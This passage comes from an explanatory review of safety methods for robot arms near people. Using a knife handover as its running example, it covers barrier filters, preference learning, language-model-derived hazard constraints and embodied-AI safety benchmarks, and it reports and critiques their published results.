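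Agarwal tested the filter in simulation with a hazard that stood still, circled, went back and forth, or moved away. An episode counted as a collision if the robot disturbed the hazard by more than a millimetre. The filter reduced collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 percent of episodes and raised task completion without a collision from 29.4 to 50.4 percent. In a separate test with stationary hazards, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered collisions from 31.3 to 25.2 percent.

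In tests with a small physical arm, the hazard was a bottle or a box. The arm touched it in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without. It completed the task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without.

With a collision rate of 27 percent, the filter is far from guaranteeing safety, and Agarwal does not claim that it does. Its barrier rule leaves out the hazard's speed, and it sometimes guarded the wrong object. If no action satisfies all the limits, the filter carries out the policy's original action, which is a dangerous default for a knife. Thumm and Althoff's shield would use its stored stop in the same situation.

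None of the five ellipsoids covers what the gripper is holding, so a knife could stick out well beyond the protected region. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) extended the protection to held objects. Its filter keeps a set of points on the arm's surface away from obstacles, and adds points around any object the gripper picks up. The filter computes h from a three-dimensional map of the surroundings by solving Poisson's equation, which gives a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle and positive in free space.

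They ran 1,600 simulated episodes with each method, including VLSA, an earlier filter that guards only the gripper:

| | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Protecting the held object greatly reduced collisions. VLPSA, the full filter, had about a third as many as VLSA, but it completed fewer tasks. In one group of tasks, it also completed fewer than the unfiltered policy, 39.0 percent compared with 49.5. Some tasks failed because the filter kept the arm from touching the object it was supposed to pick up.

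In their hardware tests, Wilkinson and colleagues removed the target object and its destination from the map so that the arm could reach them. In a handover, removing the person's hand from the map would let the robot bring the handle to it, but would also leave the fingers unprotected from the blade.

In one of these tests, an arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. h stayed positive on every part of the arm, and the arm resumed its task when the way was clear. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a fast obstacle can move before the map updates, or require the arm to dodge faster than it can move.

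### Adding the user's preferences

A filter can keep the blade away from a face without making the handover pleasant. *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024) adds user preferences on top of a verified safety controller. A user might ask for a screwdriver with the handle towards them. A language model turns the request into a sequence of actions, a short program that scores how well each motion fits it, and settings for the safety controller.

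The system chooses between motions by multiplying the probability that each will work by the probability that the user will like it. Suppose one motion for passing a knife is 95 percent likely to work but only 10 percent likely to please the user, because it offers the blade first. Another is 50 percent likely on both counts. Multiplying favours the second motion, by 0.25 to 0.095, because a motion that does badly on either count gets a low score. Adding the probabilities would favour the first, by 1.05 to 1.00.

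The safety controller can stop the arm before contact, slow it enough to allow contact, or keep contact forces low. The language model picks one of these modes and a preset group of limits, such as the one for high-risk tasks. This is convenient, but the model could pick a mode that permits contact while the arm is holding a knife.

Eighteen people tried the system with a real robot arm and a screwdriver. Of these, 83 percent agreed that it took their preferences into account, and 94 percent preferred it to a version that checked only whether the plan would work. That version was a weak comparison because it ignored how the handle should point. Each query to the language model also took about 29 seconds, which is too slow to adjust to a new request during a handover.

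Before the handovers, Thumm and colleagues let participants choose between beginner, intermediate and expert settings, each faster than the last. Half chose intermediate and half chose expert. But 16 of the 18 had experience in robotics, and people who had never worked beside a robot might well have chosen differently.

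## The case for learning each person's balance of speed and caution

The people who tried Thumm and colleagues' system could choose a speed setting and ask for a handle to point towards them. They did not have to say how many seconds of delay they would accept for an extra metre of clearance, and few people could. Preference-learning researchers believe that people nevertheless have a preferred balance between the two, and that a robot can infer it from the motions they choose and correct.

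### Learning from slightly better paths

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, taught Baxter, a two-armed robot at Cornell University, to move groceries and a kitchen knife across a checkout counter with a person standing nearby. Users only had to show the robot a path slightly better than the one it proposed, not an ideal one. They could pick the better path from a ranked list in a simulator, or hold the robot's wrist, which made the arm feel light, and move one point of the path.

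The robot gives each path a score:

score = w · φ

Here φ (phi) is a list of numbers that describe the path, and w is a list of weights, one for each number. The robot multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Some of the numbers describe the arm's posture, how much the object tilts or shakes, and how far it is from nearby surfaces. Others depend on the objects' labels, such as sharp, fragile, hot or liquid. Each pair of labels has its own weights, so the robot can learn to keep sharp things away from soft ones.

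All the weights start at zero. After each correction, the robot changes them:

new w = old w + φ(corrected path) − φ(proposed path)

This raises the weight of whatever the corrected path had more of, and lowers the weight of whatever it had less of.

Suppose the knife robot describes a path by only two numbers, its time in seconds and its exposure in metres. It proposes the direct path, and the person corrects it to the detour. The weight on time rises by 1.2 and the weight on exposure falls by 0.35. The detour now scores higher, as it should, but partly because the robot has learned to prefer slow paths. If another path takes 5.0 seconds and is just as safe as the detour, the robot will propose it next, and the person will have to correct it again.

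With these three paths, the robot needs 12 corrections before it settles on the detour if every tie goes the wrong way. Seven of them come after it proposes passing close to the face. Measuring exposure in centimetres reduces the total to two corrections, but the learned weights then treat each centimetre as worth 58 seconds. So the designer's choice of features and units still matters a lot, even when the preferences come from the user.

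The Cornell researchers' list of features also leaves out the one that matters most here, how long a motion takes. Their robot could learn how people wanted a knife carried, but not how many extra seconds they would accept to have it carried that way.

Their mathematical guarantee concerns regret, which is how far the robot's proposal falls short of the best path, according to the user's own scoring. If each correction closes at least a share α of that gap on average, then after T rounds:

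average regret ≤ 2C‖w*‖ ÷ (α√T)

‖w*‖ is the size of the user's true weights, and C is the largest size that φ can have. Another term covers corrections that achieve less than α. Quadrupling the number of corrections halves the bound, and clumsy corrections slow learning but don't prevent it.

The proof assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of the listed features. Its guarantee also has the same weakness as a safety budget, because low average regret still allows an occasional terrible proposal.

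### Five people and ten checkout tasks

To test the method, the researchers had an expert rate 1,300 paths from 1 to 5 and checked how well each planner's ranking matched the ratings. On checkout tasks with a sharp object near a person, the learning robot scored 0.90 out of 1, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. A planner with hand-coded rules scored 0.33. Of the three kinds of checkout task, the hand-coded rules fell furthest behind on this one, where a mistake could injure someone. In their later work on household tasks, Jain and colleagues found a similar difference near people, 0.78 compared with 0.40.

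Five students then trained Baxter on ten tasks each. They were satisfied after about five corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. Each student also rated the paths the others had taught the robot. These ratings differed from the ratings of their own paths by an average of 0.6 points on the five-point scale, which the researchers took to mean that preferences varied only slightly.

The individual scores fit less well with the case for learning personal preferences. Two of the five students rated the paths other people had taught higher than the paths they had taught themselves. With only five people this may be chance, but one careful teacher might be enough for a whole workshop.

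### A shared reward that only the person knows

The Cornell robot learns from corrections without considering why the person made them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated person and robot as partners in a game, which they proposed as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) adds four things to an ordinary MDP:

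- The person is a second player, with actions of their own.
- There is a set of possible objectives. In the handover, these are different values of λ.
- Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the true objective.
- The person knows the true objective. The robot starts with only a probability for each possibility, and researchers call these probabilities its belief.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward from behaviour, but it assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is not the person's best strategy in a CIRL game. The person benefits when the robot understands them, so it can be worth giving up some immediate reward to teach it.

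Suppose clutter adds one second to the detour, so that it takes 4.2 seconds. For a person with λ = 6, the direct path has a cost of 4.1, so someone who thought only about this handover would narrowly prefer it. The robot might then infer that they do not mind a blade near their face. If it used the direct path for later handovers at a clear table, each would have a cost 0.9 higher than the detour. The person may be able to prevent this by choosing the detour today, at a cost 0.1 higher than the direct path.

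### What one choice reveals about λ

People do not always choose what suits them best. Fisac and colleagues therefore describe the person as noisily rational, which means that better options are more likely but never certain:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × its value)

The coefficient β sets how reliable the person is. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always choose the best option. The robot then updates its belief with Bayes' rule:

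new probability of λ ∝ old probability × chance that someone with this λ would make this choice

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to λ = 2 and λ = 6. It offers both paths on a screen, and a person with β = 1 chooses the detour. A path's value is the negative of its cost.

| | λ = 2 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the choice | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cost of the direct path | 2.70 | 4.10 |
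| Cost of the detour | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Chance of choosing the detour | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Probability × chance | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Probability after the choice | 0.35 | 0.65 |

One choice raises the probability of λ = 6 from 0.50 to about 0.65, and five detours in a row would raise it to 0.96. With β = 5, a single choice would raise it to 0.93, so the speed of learning depends heavily on how reliable the robot assumes people to be. Like λ, β has no meaning on its own, because it multiplies a cost whose scale the designer chose.

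By the same arithmetic, one careless tap by a cautious person would be enough to bring the blade within 0.15 m of their face. With equal odds, the expected value of λ is 4, which is above the threshold of about 3.4, so the arm takes the detour. If the person then picks the direct path, the probability of λ = 6 falls to 0.32 and the expected value to 3.3, and the arm starts to take the direct path. But according to the model, even someone with λ = 6 will pick the direct path 29 percent of the time.

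### Robots that expect to be taught

The table shows only how the choice affects this handover. Fisac and colleagues also wanted to include what the choice teaches the robot. This makes the problem circular, because the person's best choice depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the person chooses. They work backwards from the last step of the task to find a way of choosing and a way of interpreting that fit each other.

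The test used a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. In one example, the person wants soup but the robot initially expects salad. The person waits one turn instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects the person to teach it can infer that anyone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it helps make soup. Without that expectation, the robot fails to work out the recipe.

With four possible recipes, the pair made the right one this often:

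| How rational the person is | Robot ignores teaching | Robot expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large when people are fairly reliable and almost disappears when they are not. The people in these tests were simulated and followed the choice rule that the robot assumed, which real workers might not do.

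A signal can also have more than one sensible meaning. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red and a blue button, each of which could stand for the object of its own colour or the other object, as long as both partners agree. In a handover, a push against the robot's arm could mean "go around" or "wait", and a robot that confused the two might hold the knife still in the wrong place.

These solutions are also hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a faster method that solves larger games, and teaching emerges from those solutions too. But the paper describes the continuous, high-dimensional real world as still far out of reach.

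### When the person misjudges what the robot has learned

To teach well, a person needs to know what the robot currently believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can calculate this or infer it from the robot's behaviour, but someone new to working with a robot arm probably cannot do either.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a model in which the person keeps and revises an estimate of the robot's belief. It represents the estimate with a particle filter, a method that tracks something hidden by keeping many guesses at once, in this case 100. Each time the robot acts, the filter gives more weight to the guesses that made the action likely, then copies guesses with high weight and drops those with low weight. In the handover, a person who saw the arm set off on the direct path would give more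 weight to the guess that the robot believed their λ was 2.

The method inferred the person's preferences better than three earlier methods in both a version of ChefWorld and a grid where two players move around to collect rewards. It also earned the most reward in the larger kitchens. Both tests were simulations that used simulated people and no physical robot.

The results again depended on β. With β = 0.5, the person's estimate of the robot's belief never settled. The estimate matched the belief after about 260 steps with β = 1, about 140 with β = 5, and about 80 with β = 10. If each step were one handover, a worker with β = 1 would need more than half of a 500-handover shift to learn the robot's belief about them.

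A correct estimate of the robot's belief did not guarantee that the robot was right about the person. The estimate matched the robot's belief sooner with β = 10 than with β = 5, but the robot ended up less sure of the true preference. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people choose fewer instructive actions.

The new method also drops the old assumption only on the person's side. When the robot chooses or interprets an action, it still calculates as if the person's estimate were correct. The researchers justify this on the grounds that the estimate will eventually become correct, but the knife poses a danger from the first handover, when the estimate may still be wrong.

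### Teaching a limit instead of a weight

Even with a perfectly learned λ, the robot still optimizes a weighted sum, so a large enough saving in time can outweigh the danger. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the robot instead learns a safety constraint from a person's corrections. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again. Every plan has to satisfy the constraint.

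A correction is only a direction, such as left or up. The person does not have to judge how far the robot should move, and the method does not use the force of their push.

Suppose the robot knows only that a person's minimum distance for the knife is somewhere between 0 and 0.80 m. It tries the middle value, 0.40 m. Its planner keeps some margin from the limit, so the blade is actually 0.55 m away when the person pushes it further off. The method draws two conclusions:

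- The person's limit is above 0.40 m, because someone with a lower limit would have had no reason to push the blade away.
- The limit is below 0.55 m, because the method assumes that people correct a robot while it is still inside the region they consider safe. Xie and colleagues argue that correcting a vehicle after it has crashed would be futile.

One push has cut the range of candidates from 0.80 m to 0.15 m. The robot next tries 0.475 m, the midpoint of the remaining range.

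Real constraints have several unknown parameters, so the candidates fill a volume instead of a line. The robot picks the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. Xie and colleagues prove that each correction then removes at least a share 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of parameters. The number of corrections the robot needs is therefore at most:

K = ln(target volume ÷ starting volume) ÷ ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

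The target volume is the volume of a small ball that fits inside the set of answers the person would accept. For a simulated pendulum with two parameters, the formula gives 16 corrections, although the paper gives about 17. The average over 50 runs was about 12 corrections. A comparison method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240.

The guarantee holds only if the starting candidates include an acceptable answer and the corrections point the right way on average. If no candidate is acceptable, the method can detect this because its guesses drift to the edge of the starting range. Wrong corrections are harder to deal with. If the person in the example was slow to react and their real limit is 0.60 m, the method has just ruled it out, and no later correction can restore it. Xie and colleagues identify such wrong cuts as the main reason for failures in their user studies.

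### Pouring water with a Franka arm

Fifteen students tested the method on a Franka robot arm. The arm had to carry a watering pot past a sink and pour at least 50 grams of water into the sink on the way, without knowing its exact size or position. When the arm tilted the pot in the wrong place, the student took hold of the arm and moved it. Each student trained the robot five times, with up to 15 corrections each time.

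The training succeeded in 84 percent of trials, after an average of 6.9 corrections. That is few corrections for people with little experience of robots, and close to the five per task at Cornell. But Xie and colleagues counted a trial as a success if enough water reached the sink, even if the arm also spilled some on the floor. They also noticed that some participants corrected the arm timidly or ineffectively because they were worried about safety. These participants would probably be more hesitant to grab an arm holding a knife instead of a watering pot.

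### Learning about danger from close passes

A person can correct only what they have seen the robot do or propose. Corrections can teach the arm that 0.15 m is too close to someone's face only after it has moved the blade that close or proposed doing so.

Xie and colleagues saw a version of this problem in a simulated game where people taught a drone to fly through a gate. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept approaching the top edge and people kept correcting it there. It learned where the top edge was but almost nothing about the bottom edge, and would have failed if sent to a lower target. Similarly, a robot arm that always approaches from a person's right could learn a careful boundary on that side and none on the left.

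Researchers avoid the danger by training the robot under safer conditions. The Cornell users watched proposed motions in a simulator before the robot carried them out, and Xie and colleagues sealed the nozzle of the watering pot during training. A company could likewise train with a rubber knife, but people may well let a rubber knife come closer to them than a steel one.

Learning quickly also makes close passes more likely. Xie and colleagues' robot needs few corrections because it tries the middle of the remaining range, but that distance may easily be too low. Starting at 0.80 m and coming closer only when someone asked it to hurry would be much safer, but learning would take longer and depend on people bothering to ask. A fixed minimum distance would also help, since the robot could then learn preferences only above it. A robot that could recognize a knife as dangerous would not have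 to learn this from a near miss.

### Silence as feedback

The Cornell system and Xie and colleagues' method both count the lack of an objection as approval. In the Cornell system, the user either corrects the robot's top proposal or lets the robot carry it out. Xie and colleagues' robot keeps its current limit until someone corrects it, and their method treats all motion before an emergency stop as safe.

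Treating silence as approval can quickly mislead a robot. Suppose a robot arm takes the direct path and assumes that a person with λ = 2 never objects to this and that a person with λ = 6 objects half the time. After five handovers without a complaint, the probability of λ = 6 falls from 0.50 to 0.03. But if the person was looking down at their work and never saw the blade, their silence provided no evidence about λ.

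Studies with real people offer little guidance on whether robots should learn each person's balance of speed and caution. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records for *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and found 20 studies that trained a robot with feedback from real people and measured the effects on both partners. Ten of these had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit the people who would use the robots. The studies often measured satisfaction or mental workload, but only one measured how safe people felt. This makes it hard to know whether people feel safer with a robot that has adopted their own balance, let alone whether the pair works better.

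Coroiu and colleagues also ran an experiment on when to ask for feedback. In a virtual-reality workshop, 44 people sorted crates that a humanoid robot brought them, and rated with a thumbs up or down whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group could open the rating screen whenever they liked, while the other group saw it after every third crate.

| | Screen appeared automatically | People opened it themselves |
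|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 23 |
| Ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 93% | 78% |

Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Unprompted ratings matched the questionnaire answers better than prompted ones did. Asking people more often produced more data but less information about safety, and most of their answers to the prompts were yes.

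The prompt may have encouraged this, because it appeared just as the robot finished a delivery. The robot also stopped automatically when it came within a metre of anyone, so people could reasonably say the distance was sufficient even if they disliked it. The participants worked at the researchers' institute, and the researchers did not use the ratings to train a robot. Still, if a robot arm regularly asked people whether its movements were all right, they might often say yes out of politeness even when it had passed too close.

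Another four people finished the experiment without giving any feedback, and Coroiu and colleagues left them out of the analysis. A robot on a factory floor would still have to hand a knife to people who give no feedback.

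## The case for judging hazards by what objects are

People expect a robot to keep a knife away from their face even when they give it no feedback, because everyone knows that knives cut. Language models have learned much of this kind of common knowledge from text. Some researchers want robots to use it so that a robot doesn't have to nearly cut someone before it learns to be careful.

A robot cannot identify a semantic hazard, such as a knife, from distance alone. A robot that feeds someone has to bring a fork right up to their mouth, but a knife at the same distance is dangerous. A safety margin of 0.50 m for every object would make feeding impossible, while a margin of zero would allow the knife as close as the fork.

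Sinha and colleagues give examples of harm without a collision, such as serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, giving a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, or leaving a blanket on a space heater. They describe physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, the judgement depends more on context and the harm takes longer to appear. The knife falls in between, since a cut is immediate but the robot has to recognize the knife first.

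Recognizing objects could also save time. Suppose 100 of the 500 handovers in a shift involve knives and the rest involve spoons. Having the arm take the detour every time adds ten minutes to the shift, while having it do so only with knives adds two.

### From a scene to a set of constraints

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a filter that works with such judgements. It has four steps:

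1. Label the scene. A depth camera takes 50 to 200 images. Software separates the objects, builds a three-dimensional cloud of points for each one, and gives it the closest name from a standard list of indoor objects.
2. Ask a language model what would be unsafe. The prompts name the object in the gripper and each object nearby. They ask which of 12 spatial relations, such as "above" or "around", would be unsafe, whether the arm should be cautious near the object, and whether the held object may rotate. The system asks about each spatial relation several times and takes the majority answer.
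3. Turn the answers into constraints. An unsafe relation becomes a smooth shape that the gripper must not enter. For "above", the shape extends upwards beyond the arm's reach. Caution lowers the speed at which the arm may approach the shape, and a ban on rotation becomes a penalty for turning.
4. Enforce the constraints. A control barrier filter finds the motion closest to the one commanded that stays out of every forbidden shape, 45 times a second.

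When the arm carries a cup of water near a laptop, it may not pass over the laptop, must approach it slowly and should keep the cup upright. None of these restrictions applies when it carries a dry sponge.

In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues added caution by cutting the permitted rate of approach to a quarter. If a designer made the same cut in the earlier barrier rule for the knife, an arm 0.60 m from a face could approach at no more than 0.05 m/s, instead of 0.20 m/s.

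The rule about rotation is weaker, because the filter penalizes turning but doesn't forbid it. The penalty only keeps the object near the angle it had when the arm picked it up, so a knife that was pointing towards somebody at that moment would tend to stay pointing that way.

### Two false alarms in every five constraints

Brunke and colleagues steered a real arm by remote control along 40 paths, with each of three set-ups: no filter, a filter against collisions only, and the semantic filter. They measured how much of the time the arm broke any constraint. Some of their results were:

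| Held object | Objects nearby | No filter | Collisions only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons, paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The researchers counted violations of constraints that their own system had generated, so the zeros in the last column show that the filter enforced those constraints, but not whether the constraints were right.

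They tested the list separately, against more than 50 constraints that they had written down as correct. When they asked the language model, GPT-4o, one question at a time, it found 99 percent of these, and 60 percent of the constraints it produced were correct. When they asked for everything at once, it found 78 percent, and 29 percent of those it produced were correct. At the rates for single questions, the model would raise about 33 false alarms and miss at most one hazard in a scene with 50 genuine hazards. The researchers also reworded the final prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so it may do less well in new scenes.

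When the object is a knife, a false alarm is much better than a miss. A false alarm still keeps the arm out of space it could have used, but this did not seem to slow people down. In a small user study, people who moved a bottle by remote control completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it. In a kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurized spray can on a stove.

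The scenes in the table had no people, and nothing moved except the arm and what it held. Brunke and colleagues leave moving surroundings to future work, so their system is not ready for a handover.

### Hard limits, and soft ones that may yield

In *Embodiment Meets Environment*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (June 2026) present E²-CARE, a system for robots that feed, wash and groom people and prepare their meals. It treats the person as part of the scene. They argue that a robot needs to know more than whether a person is near or a tool is sharp, because a blade is dangerous when it points at someone but may be safe when it points away.

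The system has two kinds of constraint. Engineers write the hard ones in advance, and the robot must never break them. For cutting with a knife, the example has three:

- Every joint stays within its range.
- The parts of the arm stay at least 0.05 m from each other.
- The robot stays at least 0.10 m from any person.

A language model generates the soft constraints from the task, the scene and the user's requests. For example, if someone is watching television while the robot feeds them, the arm should move slowly and stay out of their line of sight. The robot follows soft constraints when it can, but it is allowed to break them.

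The filter allows this by adding a slack variable s, which measures how far the motion breaks a soft constraint:

minimize |u − proposed velocity|² + s²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh − s for the soft constraint, and dh/dt ≥ −αh for the hard one

Suppose the knife has a soft distance of 0.50 m and a hard distance of 0.10 m, with α = 2 as before. The blade is 0.50 m from a face, and the robot's program calls for approaching at 0.30 m/s. The soft constraint alone would stop the arm. With the slack, the filter sets the speed to 0.15 m/s, halfway between zero and the program's speed. The arm gradually slows and ends up 0.35 m from the face.

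If the program proposes 0.50 m/s instead, the arm ends up 0.25 m away. A faster command therefore brings the blade closer, just as a larger weight on time did in the original formula. A soft constraint is another penalty on proximity, and only the hard limit holds regardless of the command.

The example's hard limit of 0.10 m is not very protective, because it would permit the direct path, which passes 0.15 m from the face. None of the three hard limits covers the blade's direction, so turning the blade away appears to be a soft constraint.

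Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes. They first gave it perfect information about each scene and compared its constraints with those of three human annotators. For preparing meals, 88 percent of the constraints it generated were valid, and it found 92 percent of those it should have. It had fewer false alarms but more misses than Brunke and colleagues reported, although the two tests used different scenes. When a knife is involved, fewer false alarms don't make up for more misses unless a hard limit covers whatever the language model leaves out.

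They then measured how much of the time the robot satisfied every constraint, using its own perception:

| Situation | E²-CARE | Brunke's method | Fixed constraints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding someone who is watching television | 96.1% | 54.3% | 42.3% |
| Cooking near the person receiving care | 92.0% | 72.0% | 69.2% |
| Cooking with a caregiver present | 82.8% | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Bathing someone in bed | 65.9% | 42.5% | 43.7% |

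Brunke's method often stopped the arm at barriers the language model had made up, or controlled the knife's angle without regard to where the person was. But its designers had tested it in scenes without people, so this comparison was bound to favour the newer system. The scores also combine hard and soft constraints, so we can't tell how often the robot broke one that was supposed to be absolute.

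In a user study, five people aged 20 to 26 prepared food beside a real robot arm. When someone came near while the arm held a knife, it turned the blade away and backed off. The participants rated this behavior as safe and appropriate. Wu and colleagues sensibly did not test the unconstrained version with sharp tools, so these ratings have no baseline.

Mapping the scene and generating the constraints takes about three seconds, almost as long as the detour. The system therefore does both only once per skill, such as cutting or peeling, while a faster detector tracks people. If a child walks up partway through a skill, the arm can keep away from them, but the language model does not update the constraints until the next skill begins.

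### What general models know about danger

Benchmarks suggest that recognizing a danger and moving safely are quite separate abilities, so this machinery may still be necessary for vision-language-action models, even though they use a single network for the whole job.

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the first of these with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. They turned US hospital reports into 319 short written scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and asked general-purpose models which injury was most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right 92.3 percent of the time on average.

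GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 points lower. The models also had to name the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s would carry a blade 0.375 m in that time.

A third test gave the models a robot's physical limits, such as the most it could lift, and asked them to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle. They pointed to an object that violated those limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. All the models did better with more time to reason, but a robot working near a person's face has little time. The smaller, faster models that might fit on a robot generally scored lower.

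Newer models have replaced all of these since September 2025, so current scores are probably higher. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with its Gemini Robotics 2 models in July. The news site IT Brief UK reports the company's own claim that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is its safest robotics model so far on the ASIMOV tests. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient because it does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

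### How safely robot models move

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, tested motion. They trained eight vision-language-action models on demonstrations without collisions, then ran them on simulated tasks in which any safety violation ended the run as a failure. These are the success rates of four models at the hardest level, which used unfamiliar objects, orientations or wording:

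| Model | Working with a person | Avoiding a hand that holds something | Gripping a safe part of an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 83.3% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 73.3% | 50.0% | 19.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.7% | 42.7% | 1.3% |
| OpenVLA | 0.7% | 0% | 4.0% |

All three skills matter when passing a knife, and even π0.5, the best model overall, safely gripped objects in unfamiliar orientations only about a third of the time. Around hands, it failed mostly by stalling, running out of time or going for the wrong object, but it also had collisions in 10 percent of runs. Over a shift of 500 handovers, the arm would hit something in 50 of them. Training on ten times as many demonstrations had reduced the collision rate only from 12.7 to 10 percent.

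Cui and colleagues tested knowledge separately, with two models built for reasoning about robot tasks. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 percent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 percent of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56 and 36 percent, respectively. The score counts only refusals of dangerous instructions, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

A network could pass the test of knowledge and still swing the knife past someone's face. Sinha and colleagues call this reasoning-action misalignment, in which a robot produces a sensible plan and then acts against it. *HazardArena* (2026) describes a way to look for this problem using pairs of tasks that require the same movement but only one of which is safe, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. A robot that does the first and also attempts the second can perform the movement but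 lacks the judgement to avoid it when it is unsafe.

Ordinary success rates can hide a lot of unsafe behaviour. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rescored existing simulated tasks for safety. It counted a run as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushed with more than 200 newtons, moved an unrelated object by more than 5 mm, or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen models completed over 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, yet 18 to 28 percent of their runs were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 percent of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

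Many of these violations are minor, and the scenes contained no people. Nudging a salt shaker by 5 mm is much less dangerous than having a knife near someone's eye. Fan and colleagues therefore also score the severity of each violation and drop rules that conflict with the task, using exceptions they wrote themselves. For example, they drop the tilt limit when the robot puts a bottle in a wine rack. When they trained π0.5 further on their safety labels, its share of safe runs in one set of tasks rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent.

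Nearly all these results come from simulation. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey published in October, points out that resetting a simulated run does not show that a robot could recover from the same mistake in the physical world.

### Filters that have to find the obstacle

A filter can make up for some of these weaknesses if it is given the right object to avoid. *VLSA* used a vision-language model to assess the scene. It also introduced SafeLIBERO to test its filter, a set of 16 simulated tasks with everyday objects placed near the target or in the arm's way.

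Such models are too slow to run at every step, so these filters usually identify the obstacle once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a faster method that uses π0.5 itself. The network has many attention heads, small components that weight some parts of the image more than others. One of them reliably puts most weight on the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, reads this head at every step and treats everything else as an obstacle.

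They compared it with an unfiltered arm and with a filter that received the correct obstacle from the simulator at the start but never updated its position. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the results were:

| | Collisions | Task success | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles stay still: no filter | 82% | 56% | 16% |
| Obstacles stay still: identified once | 21% | 70% | 59% |
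| Obstacles stay still: KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 57% |
| Obstacles move: no filter | 76% | 69% | 21% |
| Obstacles move: identified once | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| Obstacles move: KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 56% |

Identifying an obstacle only once is nearly useless if it then moves, which is a serious problem when the obstacle is a person. KNOWS handled movement much better and, on average, did not reduce success compared with the unfiltered arm. Success rose in seven of the twelve settings but fell in the other five, including all three with long tasks, where it dropped by 9.5 to 18 percentage points.

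In July, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) reported a newer method in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*. In the group of SafeLIBERO tasks that varies the object, it avoided collisions in 84 percent of runs on average, compared with 75 percent for the VLSA filter and 23 percent for unfiltered π0.5. It also completed the most tasks, at 86 percent, but took about 50 percent more steps than the VLSA filter.

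Safety depends on more than avoiding the right object. KNOWS does not distinguish a knife in the gripper from a spoon, and it protects only the gripper end of the arm. It also relies on the policy to choose the right target. If someone extended KNOWS to people and a faulty policy steered the arm toward a person's face, KNOWS would stop treating the face as an obstacle.

### An exact filter with the wrong label

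Critics of semantic methods can point out that the mathematics guarantees safety only if the labels are correct. If the software labels a knife as a ruler, the filter will enforce the rules for rulers instead of those for knives. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system's overall safety depends on accurate perception.

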